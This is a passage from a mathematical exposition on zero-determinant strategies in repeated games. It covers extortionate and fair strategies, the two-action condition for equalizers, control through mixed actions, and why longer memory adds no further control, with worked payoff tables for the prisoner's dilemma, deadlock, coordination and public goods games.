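| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 1 and 1 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.69 and 2.23 |
| Equalizer, K = 2 | 3.67 and 2 | 0.75 and 2 |

The two kinds of strategy can be compared on a diagram with Y's average payoff on the horizontal axis and X's on the vertical axis. The possible pairs of average payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3) for CC, (5, 0) for CD, (1, 1) for DD and (0, 5) for DC. A fair strategy confines the result to the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3). An equalizer with K = 2 confines it to the vertical line between (2, 0.75) and (2, 3.67). Y can still move the result along either line, which changes both payoffs on the diagonal but only X's on the vertical line. The relation with κ = 2 is a line through (2, 2), and raising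 χ rotates it about that point from the diagonal towards the vertical.

The diagram also shows why tit-for-tat can only equalize payoffs, as Ueda found. Tit-for-tat leads to (3, 3) against a constant cooperator and (1, 1) against a constant defector, and the diagonal is the only straight line through both points.

Extortion gives X the larger gain, but X still needs Y to cooperate. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment with human participants in which extortioners outscored each of their opponents but earned less than generous players did. People refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though this lowered their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortioners earned more than generous players when the game was long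 enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. People's resentment of an unfair split may therefore depend on whether they know a computer is imposing it.

### Is an equal split a fair one?

Equal payoffs may be low, as they are when tit-for-tat meets a constant defector and both players average 1. Every fair memory-one strategy has this problem, since p_DD = 0 means that X never cooperates first after mutual defection. Y decides where on the diagonal they end up. If Y tosses a coin each round, for example, both average 2.25.

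Two fair players still don't control the level of their payoffs, because both enforce the same equation. Suppose both use q = 1/2 and start with one cooperating and the other defecting. They soon settle, with equal probability, into permanent cooperation, where each gets 3, or permanent defection, where each gets 1.

Another difficulty arises when the players' positions differ. Dimou and McAvoy consider an asymmetric donation game in which X can pay 1 to give Y 3, while Y can pay 1 to give X only 2:

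| Outcome (X, Y) | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Y's payoff − X's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| CD | −1 | 3 | +4 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation gives Y twice as much as X. One could call it fair to preserve this ratio, since it reflects what each player pays and receives when both cooperate, or one could insist on equal payoffs. Dimou and McAvoy reserve the word "fair" for the proportional split and call the other one "equality". (Most of the literature, including the definition used here, calls equality fair.)

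In the undiscounted game, X can enforce either the proportional split or equal payoffs. Tit-for-tat enforces the proportional split. If Y cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, so does X, and X averages 2y − y = y while Y averages 3y − y = 2y. To enforce equality, X has to cooperate less often than Y, because Y gains 4 points relative to X each time X cooperates, while X gains only 3 relative to Y each time Y cooperates. X can do this by cooperating with probability 3/4 after Y cooperates and never after Y defects. If Y always cooperates, both players then average 1.25. Their combined payoff is 2.5, compared with 3 under tit-for-tat, whereas enforcing equality in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't lower the combined payoff.

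With discounting, Dimou and McAvoy show that X can enforce only equality, and only if the discount factor δ is at least 3/4. X responds to Y's cooperation one round late, when payoffs count for less, but can still enforce equality as long as 4 points in the next round are worth at least 3 points now. X can do this by opening with defection and then cooperating with probability 3/(4δ) after each round in which Y cooperates. At δ = 3/4 this is tit-for-tat with an opening defection. The proportional split depends on twice X's payoff minus Y's, which each player's cooperation moves by 5, in opposite directions. Because X's 5 points come a round later, any discounting makes them too small to offset Y's 5, so exact control requires an undiscounted game. The same is true of equality in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each player's cooperation moves the payoff gap by 5.

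Y can't enforce equal payoffs in this game, because if X always cooperates, Y finishes every round at least 1 point ahead, whatever Y does. Only X, whose cooperation is worth more, can enforce them. Against a Y who always cooperates, doing so raises X's payoff from 1 to 1.25 and cuts Y's from 2 to 1.25.

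## Which stage games allow control: the two-action condition

In the asymmetric donation game, X can equalize the payoffs because X's cooperation always leaves Y ahead in the round and X's defection never does. Y cannot equalize them, because Y may finish ahead whichever action Y takes.

Ueda's 2022 theorem turns this observation into a test for any stage game with finitely many actions. Until then, researchers had found ZD strategies one game at a time. They knew the prisoner's dilemma allowed them and rock-paper-scissors did not, but they had no general rule.

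### The theorem

Suppose X wants some quantity B to average zero, and write B(x, y) for its value when X plays x and Y plays y. For an equalizer, B is Y's payoff minus K. For a fair strategy, it is X's payoff minus Y's. X has a ZD strategy controlling B exactly when B is not zero in every outcome and X has two different actions, x⁺ and x⁻, such that

$$B(x^+,y)\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad B(x^-,y)\le 0\qquad\text{for every action }y\text{ of Y}.$$

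This is the *two-action condition*. With several opponents, y stands for all their actions together. The 2022 paper proves the theorem for linear combinations of payoffs, and *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda, 2023) restates it for any quantity B.

The requirement that B is not always zero excludes cases where there is nothing to control. If both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, neither has to enforce equality.

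The proof needs a definition of ZD strategies that works for more than two actions. Let X attach a number c, called a weight, to each action. A memory-one strategy is a ZD strategy controlling B if, after every outcome (x, y),

$$\sum_a c_a\,T(a\mid x,y)\;-\;c_x=B(x,y),$$

where T(a | x, y) is the probability that X plays a next. The left-hand side is the expected change in weight between X's last action and X's next one. In the prisoner's dilemma equalizer, cooperating has weight 0 and defecting has weight W, so weight measures harshness.

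As in the proof of Akin's lemma, the changes cancel except for the first and last weights, so the average of B tends to zero.

### Why X needs the two actions

Suppose X has a ZD strategy controlling B. After X plays the action with the largest weight, X's next action can't have a larger weight, so the expected change in weight is zero or negative whatever Y did. This change equals B, so B is at or below zero whenever X plays that action. Similarly, B is at or above zero whenever X plays the action with the smallest weight. These must be different actions, because if all the weights were equal, the expected change would always be zero, and so would B.

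In the equalizer, for example, X can't punish Y more harshly than by defecting. If Y could still earn more than K against a defecting X, X couldn't bring Y's payoff down to K.

### Why the two actions are enough

Now suppose X has the two actions and plays only these. Let W be the largest absolute value B can take. After x⁺, X switches to x⁻ with probability B/W. After x⁻, X switches to x⁺ with probability −B/W. The two-action condition ensures that neither probability is negative. If x⁺ has weight 0 and x⁻ has weight W, the expected change in weight after each round is B.

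McAvoy and Hauert's *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) had already introduced such *two-point* strategies and shown that the two-action condition is sufficient for them. Ueda then proved that the condition is also necessary when the number of actions is finite. X therefore gains no extra targets by using a third action, though using only two can narrow the range of payoffs the players can reach.

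A two-point strategy also does not quite meet the definition above, which must hold after every action X could have played, including those X never intends to use. Ueda's 2023 paper gives a construction that uses all of X's actions. X arranges them in a line, with x⁺ at one end, x⁻ at the other and the rest in any order between them. If B was positive in the last round, X moves one place towards x⁻ with probability B/W. If B was negative, X moves one place towards x⁺ with probability −B/W. Otherwise X repeats the last action. B can have either sign at the intermediate actions, but at each end it can only have the sign that moves X back along the line, so the rule never requires a move past the end.

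As an example, suppose X can give Y a large gift worth 6, a small gift worth 3 or nothing, while Y can pay 1 to help X or not. X wants Y to average 2.5. The large gift always leaves Y above this target and no gift always leaves Y below it, while the small gift can do either. The largest difference from the target is 3.5, which gives these rules:

| X's last action | Y's last action | Y's payoff − 2.5 | X's next action (otherwise the same again) |
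|---|---|---|---|
| Large gift | Helped | +2.5 | Small gift with probability 5/7 |
| Large gift | Did not help | +3.5 | Small gift for certain |
| Small gift | Helped | −0.5 | Large gift with probability 1/7 |
| Small gift | Did not help | +0.5 | No gift with probability 1/7 |
| No gift | Helped | −3.5 | Small gift for certain |
| No gift | Did not help | −2.5 | Small gift with probability 5/7 |

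If Y always helps, X gives the large gift in a sixth of the rounds and the small gift in the rest, so Y averages 5/6 + 10/6 = 2.5. If Y never helps, X gives nothing in a sixth of the rounds and the small gift in the rest, so Y again averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

The intermediate step makes X slower to respond. In Ueda's 2026 limit, Y's expected total can differ from the target by at most the gap between X's largest and smallest weights. With three actions in a line, that gap is 7 points, because each of the two steps adds 3.5. If X used only two actions, the large gift and no gift, the gap would be 3.5 points.

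### The test for equalizers

For an equalizer, the condition is about how well Y can do against each of X's actions. X needs a kind action that guarantees Y at least K and a harsh action that limits Y to at most K. With s_Y for Y's payoff in a round, this is

$$\max_y\, s_Y(x^-,y)\;\le\;K\;\le\;\min_y\, s_Y(x^+,y).$$

Control requires that the lowest payoff Y can get against X's kind action be at least the highest Y can get against X's harsh action. X's own payoffs don't matter. One can check a game by listing Y's lowest and highest payoffs against each of X's actions and seeing whether one action's lowest is at least another's highest.

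Here are the results for five games with two actions each:

| Game | Y's payoffs under X's first action | Y's payoffs under X's second action | Values X can fix for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Snowdrift | 3 or 5 | 1 or 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Stag hunt | 10 or 8 | 0 or 8 | 8 only |
| Deadlock | 1 or 3 | 0 or 2 | none |
| Coordination | 2 or 0 | 0 or 1 | none |

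In the first four games, X's first action is to cooperate and X's second is to defect. Y's payoffs appear in the order of Y's actions, with cooperation first.

*Snowdrift*, also called chicken, has T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so each would rather cooperate if the other defects. When X defects, Y's best reply is now to cooperate, but the most Y can get is still 1. X can therefore fix Y's average payoff at the same values as in the prisoner's dilemma, with different probabilities. For K = 2, X cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 after CC, CD, DC and DD. If Y always defects, X cooperates in 2/5 of the rounds and Y averages 2/5 × 5 = 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in half of the rounds and Y averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

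The *stag hunt* numbers come from *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013), a thesis that worked out the equalizers of several two-action games before the general theorem existed. Two players get 10 each if they hunt a stag together, while a player who hunts smaller game alone gets 8 whatever the other does. X can fix Y's payoff only at 8, because Y can always secure 8 by hunting alone. In Roemheld's general version, a player who hunts smaller game gets T if the other hunts the stag and P if neither hunts it, and X can fix Y's payoff at any value from P to T.

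*Deadlock* has T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, so both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. X's cooperation adds only 1 point to Y's payoff, whichever action Y takes. This is too little to offset the 2 points Y gains by defecting, whichever action X takes. Y gets at least 2 by always defecting and at most 1 by always cooperating, so no strategy of X's can give Y the same payoff in both cases.

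The *coordination game* fails for a different reason. Both players get 2 if they both choose the first action, 1 if they both choose the second and 0 if they choose differently. Each of X's actions is good for Y if Y chooses the same action and bad for Y otherwise. X can affect Y's payoff a great deal but has no action that is always good or always bad for Y.

The *battle of the sexes*, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fails in the same way. With Roemheld's payoffs, Y gets 3 or 1 under one of X's actions and 1 or 5 under the other. Y's lowest payoff under each action is 1, which is less than the highest payoff under the other.

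By Roemheld's formula for symmetric two-action games, X can fix Y's payoff at any value from the larger of S and P to the smaller of R and T. In deadlock, this range would run from 2 to 1, so it is empty. The formula assumes that X's cooperation benefits Y. If X's defection benefits Y instead, the range runs from the larger of R and T to the smaller of S and P.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Whichever action X picks, Y gets −1, 0 or 1 depending on Y's choice, so Y's worst possible payoff is always −1 and the best is always 1. X can't control any other linear combination of payoffs either. The two players' payoffs always sum to zero, so every such combination is a multiple of Y's payoff plus a constant, and it takes the same three values under each of X's actions. If one action kept it at or above zero and another kept it at or below zero, it would have to be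 zero in every outcome.

Ueda gives an even smaller example, in which both players get 1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ. X has no ZD strategy that controls payoffs in this game, even though the players' interests coincide. Whether X can control payoffs depends on how Y's payoff varies with the two actions, and conflict between the players is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

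### More than one opponent or game

The test also shows how X's control weakens in larger groups. In the *public goods game*, each of N players can contribute an amount c to a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor r, between 1 and N, and everyone gets an equal share, even those who contributed nothing. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (Ueda and Fujita, 2025) shows when X can fix the sum of the other players' payoffs.

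With four players and c = 1, X's contribution raises the other three players' combined payoff by 3r/4. If all three of them contribute instead of none, their combined payoff changes by 3(3r/4 − 1). With r = 1.6, these changes are 1.2 and 0.6, so X can fix the others' combined payoff anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2. With r = 3, the changes are 2.25 and 3.75, so X has no equalizer.

In general, r can be at most N/(N − 2), which is 2 for four players, 1.25 for ten and about 1.02 for a hundred. A single player in a large group therefore has this kind of control only if r is barely above 1. A higher r increases what the others gain from X's contribution, but above the limit they can gain even more from their own contributions.

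Players may also meet in several games at once. Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, shows that a ZD strategy for such a combination can exist only if one exists for at least one of the games separately. For equalizers, this follows from adding payoffs across the games. The lowest total payoff Y can get under X's kind action is the sum of the lowest payoffs in each game, and the highest total under X's harsh action is the sum of the highest payoffs in each game. If the first sum is at least as large as the second, then in at least one game the lowest payoff under the kind action must be at least as large as the highest under the harsh action.

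The other games don't have to pass, however. Suppose X and Y play the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game side by side. X can guarantee Y a total of at least 3 + 0 = 3 by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. X can limit Y to 1 + 1 = 2 by defecting there and choosing the second action in the coordination game. So X can fix Y's total at any value from 2 to 3, even though no ZD strategy lets X fix Y's payoff when they play only the coordination game.

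### What the theorem covers

Ueda's theorem applies to undiscounted games in which the stage game stays the same and X observes every action without error. Ueda notes that discounting and imperfect observation generally leave fewer ZD strategies available. Nakamura and Ueda find that when the stage game changes between rounds, a corresponding condition is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

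The theorem also covers only ZD strategies, so X may still have control in a game that fails the test. X has none in deadlock, as Y's two constant strategies show. In the coordination game, however, X can fix Y's payoff without using memory by choosing the first action with probability 1/3 in every round, since Y then expects 2/3 from either action. This is not a ZD strategy in the original game because X's next action does not depend on the last round in the way the definition requires.

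### Continuous actions

McAvoy and Hauert's construction also works in games with infinitely many actions, such as those where players choose how much to give or produce. Their general result replaces the list of weights with a bounded function of X's action. X can still use a two-point strategy if two suitable actions exist and B is bounded.

Proving that X needs two such actions is harder. The proof for finitely many actions picks the action with the largest weight, but an infinite set may have no such action, just as there is no largest number below 1. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025), which studies firms choosing how much to produce, proves that the condition is necessary for two-point strategies but leaves open whether it is necessary for all ZD strategies.

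Ueda and Fujita study a particular kind of continuous game, made by taking a game with finitely many actions and treating each mixed action as an action in its own right. They call this *continuous relaxation*. X now needs two mixed actions, one that keeps the expected value of B at or above zero and one that keeps it at or below zero. Writing p(x) for the probability that X gives to action x, they show that this is equivalent to

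$$\min_p\max_y\sum_x p(x)\,B(x,y)\;\le\;0\;\le\;\max_p\min_y\sum_x p(x)\,B(x,y).$$

We need to check only Y's original actions, because Y's mixtures just average over them. Any game that passes the original test also passes this one, since playing an action for certain is a special case of mixing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, relaxation leaves the range of targets for Y's payoff at 1 to 3 but gives X more ways to reach each target. For K = 2, X can use any probability of cooperating up to 1/4 as the harsh action and any probability of at least 2/3 as the kind one. Ueda and Fujita simulated the strategy that uses exactly 1/4 and 2/3 against a thousand randomly chosen opponents, and Y averaged 2 each time.

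Other games become controllable only after relaxation. Ueda and Fujita construct one with three actions, in which Y's payoffs are:

| X's action | Y plays 1 | Y plays 2 | Y plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −7/3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −3/2 |
| Harsh mixture: 1/3 of action 1, 2/3 of action 2 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/9 |
| Kind mixture: 2/3 of action 2, 1/3 of action 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

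Each of X's original actions can give Y either a positive or a negative payoff, so none of them can serve as the kind or the harsh action for a target of zero. The two mixtures can fill these roles, and X holds Y's average payoff at zero by moving between them.

In some games the kind and the harsh mixture are the same. That mixture makes B zero on average whatever Y does, so X repeats it every round, a strategy Ueda and Fujita call *one-point*. In rock-paper-scissors, X plays each action with probability 1/3 and Y averages 0. In matching pennies, where X wins 1 from Y if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ, X plays each side with probability 1/2 and Y again averages 0. In a battle of the sexes, suppose Y gets 1 at X's favourite place, 2 at Y's own and 0 if they miss each other. X then chooses X's favourite with probability 2/3, and Y averages 2/3. X cannot set any other target in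 these three games.

When players randomize in a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixture makes the other indifferent among the actions the other uses. X's equilibrium mixture therefore fixes Y's payoff if Y's equilibrium mixture includes all of Y's actions. If Y's mixture leaves out an action, that action may give Y a lower payoff, and then X's mixture doesn't fix Y's payoff for every strategy Y might use.

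Ueda and Fujita don't know whether their condition is necessary for every ZD strategy in a relaxed game, but a short argument suggests that it is. Even if no mixture has the largest weight, X can choose a sequence of mixtures whose weights approach the upper limit. The expected weight has less and less room to rise after these mixtures, so any positive value B can take against them shrinks to zero. Because the probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, some of these mixtures converge to a single mixture, and because B varies continuously with the probabilities, that mixture keeps B at or below zero. The same argument from the lower limit gives the other mixture.

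The strategies in Ueda and Fujita's model respond to the players' mixed actions from the previous round, which an individual opponent normally can't see. Ueda and Fujita therefore treat each player as a population, so that a mixed action is the share of members taking each action, which everyone can observe. One-point strategies don't need this assumption, because X never responds to Y's actions.

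## Control through mixed actions and the limits of memory

Ueda and Tanaka proved that rock-paper-scissors has no ZD strategy before a general test existed. They first showed that zero was the only payoff X could possibly fix. If X could fix X's own payoff at some other number, Y could do the same by symmetry, and the two payoffs would not sum to zero. Then they ruled out zero. Yet X can keep Y's expected payoff at zero by playing each action a third of the time, since Y then wins, loses or ties with equal probability whatever Y picks.

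Both statements are true because a ZD strategy must do more than enforce a payoff. X must give each action a weight so that, after every outcome, the expected change in weight equals the quantity X controls. If X always mixes equally, the expected next weight is the average of the three weights, so the expected change depends only on X's last action. But after X plays rock, Y's payoff is −1, 0 or 1 depending on what Y played, so no set of weights can match it.

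Under a ZD strategy, a round's payoff can miss the target and later rounds make up for it. Equal mixing keeps the expected payoff on target in every round, so no later correction is needed. Y's expected total is exactly zero after any number of rounds, though the actual total varies, with a standard deviation of about 82 points after 10,000 rounds.

A strategy can enforce a payoff without being a ZD strategy, even in games that have ZD strategies. In an example from Dimou and McAvoy, X's two actions give X −1 and +1 when Y plays Y's first action, and −2 and +2 when Y plays the second. X can fix X's own expected payoff at zero by tossing a fair coin each round, which is not a ZD strategy. But the game meets the two-action condition, so X could also fix this payoff at zero with a ZD strategy.

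### The interval of enforceability

Dimou and McAvoy ask what X can enforce with any strategy at all. Let φ be the quantity that X wants to average zero, and write φ(p, y) for its expected value when X uses the mixed action p and Y plays y. Against a given p, Y can push φ up to some highest value, the *ceiling* of p, and down to some lowest value, its *floor*. The *interval of enforceability* runs from the lowest ceiling to the highest floor that X can impose:

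$$J(\varphi)=\Big[\min_p\max_y\varphi(p,y),\;\;\max_p\min_y\varphi(p,y)\Big].$$

X can enforce φ = 0 exactly when zero lies in this interval. If the lowest ceiling is above the highest floor, the interval is empty and X can't hold φ at any value. (This settles whether X can enforce the relation if the game goes on long enough. How long is enough is a separate question.)

For an equalizer, it is easier to compute the range of payoffs X can fix for Y and check whether it contains the target K. In the prisoner's dilemma, if X cooperates with probability p, Y expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. The ceiling, 1 + 4p, has a minimum of 1 at p = 0, and the floor, 3p, has a maximum of 3 at p = 1. X can therefore fix Y's payoff anywhere from 1 to 3, as before.

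Ueda and Fujita had found the same pair of inequalities for their relaxed games, but their strategies required everyone to observe the mixed actions. In Dimou and McAvoy's result, the players see only each other's actual actions.

### Two mixtures are enough

If zero is in the interval, X has a kind mixture that keeps φ at or above zero and a harsh mixture that keeps it at or below zero. X can enforce φ = 0 by combining the two. In each round X uses the kind mixture with probability p and the harsh one otherwise. After seeing Y's action y, X changes p to

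$$p'=p-\frac{\varphi(p,y)}{W},$$

where φ(p, y) is now the expected value of φ under the combined mixture, and W is at least as large as any value, positive or negative, that φ can take against either of the two. If φ was positive in expectation, X becomes harsher, and if it was negative, X becomes kinder.

The new p is always a valid probability because it is an average of 1 − φ(kind, y)/W and −φ(harsh, y)/W, with weights p and 1 − p, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

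Rearranging the rule gives φ(p, y) = W(p − p′). Over n rounds, the terms cancel as they do in Ueda's 2026 limit for ZD strategies, so the expected total of φ always stays between −W and W.

Dimou and McAvoy call this a *two-point reactive learning strategy*. Reactive learning strategies, which McAvoy and Nowak introduced in 2019, respond to Y's last action and to X's own last mixed action. A memory-one strategy also responds to Y's last action, but it uses the action X drew from the mixed action instead of the mixed action itself.

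The three-action game from the previous section, which has no equalizer among its ZD strategies, shows the difference. For a target of zero, X's harsh mixture was 1/3 of action 1 and 2/3 of action 2, and the kind mixture was 2/3 of action 2 and 1/3 of action 3. The largest value Y's expected payoff takes against either, in size, is 1/3, so W = 1/3. These are the resulting probabilities that X uses the kind mixture next:

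| X's last mixture | Y played 1 | Y played 2 | Y played 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (p = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Harsh (p = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

For any p in between, X averages the two rows. So p becomes 1 − p if Y played 1, stays the same if Y played 2, and becomes (p + 2)/6 if Y played 3. If Y always plays 3, p settles at 2/5, where Y's expected payoff is 2/5 × 1/6 − 3/5 × 1/9 = 0. If Y always plays 1, p alternates between two values, and Y's gains and losses cancel over every two rounds. If Y always plays 2, Y expects zero in every round.

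Y can't do better by watching X's actions and reacting to them. X's mixed action depends only on what Y has played, so the actions X draws carry no information about what X will do next. Dimou and McAvoy prove that if such a strategy works against every fixed sequence of actions, it works against every opponent. The coin-tossing strategy from the first section worked against fixed sequences but failed against an opponent who copied X. The theorem doesn't apply to it because X's later actions depended on X's own first draw.

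Sometimes X can ignore X's own last mixture too. Dimou and McAvoy show that this is possible whenever φ is *additive*, meaning that it is a number depending only on X's action plus a number depending only on Y's. They study a donation game with two sizes of gift, where a small gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the other player, and a large one costs 2.5 and is worth 4. X can fix Y's payoff at 1 by refunding whatever Y spent in the last round and adding 1:

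| Y's last action | Y's cost | Value X should give on average | Probability of a large gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Small gift | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Large gift | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7/8 |

X gives nothing the rest of the time. The highest payoff X can fix for Y this way is 1.5, because a large gift is worth 4 and X may have to refund 2.5 of that. This is less than the 2 that each player gets when both give small gifts.

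### Why a longer memory adds nothing

The strategies so far use only the previous round. Dimou and McAvoy prove that X gains no further control by keeping a full record of the game and punishing Y for patterns of behaviour. If X can enforce a relation with some strategy, however much of the history it uses, X can enforce the same relation with a two-point reactive learning strategy.

The proof is simplest without discounting. Suppose X has no kind mixture. Then for every mixed action X could use, Y has a reply that makes the expected value of φ negative, so the highest floor is a negative number, −a. An opponent can work out from the history which mixed action X is about to use and play the reply that minimizes the expected value of φ. That expected value is then at most −a in every round, so φ can't average zero. X must therefore have a kind mixture and, by the same argument, a harsh one,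 which are all a two-point strategy needs.

This opponent has to know X's strategy, but enforcement must hold against every strategy Y could use, including the one that gives these replies. X's memory doesn't help because the opponent can use the same history to predict X's next mixed action. The opponent can't predict only the result of X's random draw, and X makes a new draw every round no matter how little X remembers.

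With discounting, the proof finds the two mixtures within X's original strategy. After any sequence of actions by Y, the rest of the game must contribute a certain amount, here called the balance, to bring the discounted total of φ to zero. The balance starts at zero and stays bounded because φ is bounded. When the balance is as large as it ever gets, or very nearly, the next balance can't be much larger, whatever Y does, and it counts for less because it comes a round later. The current round must therefore contribute at least zero, up to a small error, so X's mixed action at that point is a kind mixture or very close to one. A point where the balance is lowest gives the harsh mixture in the same way. Dimou and McAvoy then check that X can combine the two at the original discount factor.

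Press and Dyson had earlier proved a theorem that the opponent, Y, gains nothing by remembering more than a memory-one X does. Ueda and Tanaka took this to mean that studying memory-one strategies should be sufficient, but the theorem leaves open whether X could enforce more by remembering more. X cannot, provided that X may remember a mixed action rather than just the action drawn from it.

That proviso matters because a single probability can store a lot of history. In the three-action game, each time Y plays 3, the new p depends on the old one, which depended on the one before it, and so on back to the start. Dimou and McAvoy acknowledge this, describing their strategies as "rolling up" longer histories into richer information that X carries from round to round. X's memory is short when counted in rounds, but X has to store an exact number.

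X can avoid even this in an undiscounted game by choosing one of the two mixtures at random and remembering which one it was. The table for the three-action game then gives the probabilities for X's next choice. For example, after using the kind mixture and seeing Y play 3, X uses it again with probability 1/2. Y may be able to guess from X's actions which mixture X is using, but this doesn't help Y, because the chance of a switch offsets what Y expects to gain against either mixture. So X needs to remember only Y's last action and which of the two mixtures X used.

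### Testing a game by computer

Searching through strategies quickly becomes impractical as their memory gets longer. If both players have k actions, a strategy that remembers m rounds has (k − 1)k^(2m) free probabilities. With three actions, there are 18 free probabilities for one round of memory, 162 for two and 1,458 for three.

The memory theorem makes that search unnecessary. To find the highest floor, we need only the probabilities p₁, p₂, … in X's mixed action and one more unknown, z. We make z as large as possible, subject to

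$$z\le\sum_i p_i\,\varphi(i,y)\ \text{ for every action } y,\qquad p_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

To find the lowest ceiling, we reverse the first inequality and make z as small as possible. Both problems are *linear programs*, which maximize or minimize a linear expression under linear constraints. Computers can solve them in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. To check whether X can enforce φ = 0 by repeating a single mixed action, we solve another linear program, looking for probabilities that make the sum zero for every y.

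For the three-action game, there are four unknowns instead of 18 or more:

| | X's mixture of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Y's expected payoff from actions 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ceiling, −1/19 | 6/19, 13/19, 0 | −5/19, −1/19, −1/19 |
| Highest floor, 1/11 | 0, 7/11, 4/11 | 3/11, 1/11, 1/11 |

X can therefore fix Y's average at any value from about −0.05 to 0.09. Ueda and Fujita's example used only the target zero.

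### The coordination game and deadlock

The coordination game and deadlock both failed the two-action condition, but they differ in how much X can do with mixed actions.

The coordination game pays both players 2 or 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. If X chooses the first action with probability p, Y expects 2p from the first action and 1 − p from the second:

| p | Y's first action | Y's second action | Floor | Ceiling |
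|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The lowest ceiling and the highest floor are both 2/3, at p = 1/3, the mixture that fixed Y's payoff in the previous section.

X can hold every opponent's average payoff only at 2/3. Suppose Y also chooses the first action with probability 1/3 in every round. Y then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 when X chooses the first action and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 when X chooses the second, so Y averages 2/3 whatever X does.

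The players always get the same payoff, so by fixing the opponent's average at 2/3, X also limits itself to 2/3. Both could get 2 by settling on the first action.

X can fix exactly one value because Y's payoff stays the same if the players swap actions. Dimou and McAvoy's result on symmetric quantities implies that the interval is always a single point in such games.

In deadlock, T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. If X cooperates with probability p, Y expects p from cooperating and 2 + p from defecting. The lowest ceiling is 2, when X always defects, and the highest floor is 1, when X always cooperates. The interval is empty because no value is both at least 2 and at most 1.

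Neither mixed actions nor any amount of memory gives X control, because against the two constant opponents from the previous section, X still can't push the defector's payoff below 2 or raise the cooperator's above 1.

In deadlock, X can still choose any average payoff for Y from 2 to 3 if Y always defects. Suppose X's cooperation added g to Y's payoff instead of 1. The lowest ceiling would still be 2, and the highest floor would be g, so X could fix Y's payoff once g reached 2. With g = 2, X could fix it only at 2, and with g = 3, anywhere from 2 to 3.

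### The opponent's power over their own payoff

In both games, we could find the limits of X's control by looking at opponents who never react to X. This works in every game, and it explains why the stage game restricts control. The argument goes as follows:

1. An equalizer has to work against every opponent, including one who repeats the same mixed action forever.
2. Suppose one of Y's mixed actions guarantees Y an expected payoff of at least G in each round, whatever X does. By repeating it, Y averages at least G. X therefore can't fix Y's payoff below G.
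3. Suppose another of Y's mixed actions never gives Y more than L in expectation, whatever X does. By repeating that one, Y averages at most L. X therefore can't fix Y's payoff above L.
4. If G is greater than L, no target is left, and X has no equalizer.
5. Now let G be the highest payoff Y can guarantee and L the lowest limit Y can put on Y's own payoff. If G is at most L, X can fix Y's payoff at any value from G to L.

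The first four steps need only arithmetic. The fifth uses John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928, which implies that the highest payoff Y can guarantee with a mixed action equals the lowest ceiling X can impose on Y's payoff with a mixed action. So X has a harsh mixture that holds Y to at most G. Similarly, the lowest limit Y can put on Y's own payoff equals the highest floor X can impose, so X has a kind mixture that gives Y at least L. With these two mixtures, X can use a two-point strategy for any target between G and L.

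Equalizers are therefore impossible exactly when Y can guarantee more by one way of playing than another way of playing could ever yield.

| Game | Most Y can guarantee (G) | Lowest limit Y can set (L) | Values X can fix for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, by defecting | 3, by cooperating | 1 to 3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0, by mixing equally | 0, by mixing equally | 0 only |
| Coordination | 2/3, by playing the first action 1/3 of the time | 2/3, by the same mixture | 2/3 only |
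| Deadlock | 2, by defecting | 1, by cooperating | none |

As the first section noted, hitting a target against a known opponent is easier than enforcing it against all opponents. The minimax theorem shows that, when the known opponents are those who repeat one mixed action, both tasks are possible for exactly the same targets. If X could hit K against each of these opponents, knowing in advance which one was present, then G ≤ K ≤ L, and X has a single strategy that gives every opponent K. X needs enough influence over Y's payoff in the stage game, but doesn't need to know who the opponent is.

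The value G is also Y's minimax value, the punishment payoff in the folk theorem. X can hold Y's payoff to at most G in every game, even in deadlock, where X can't fix it at any value.

The limit L may not predict how self-interested players behave, because the opponents who set it keep their own payoffs low whatever X does. In deadlock, a Y who cares only about Y's own payoff might well always defect, and X could then choose Y's average payoff. But X would be relying on Y's incentives, as in the folk theorem, rather than enforcing a payoff.

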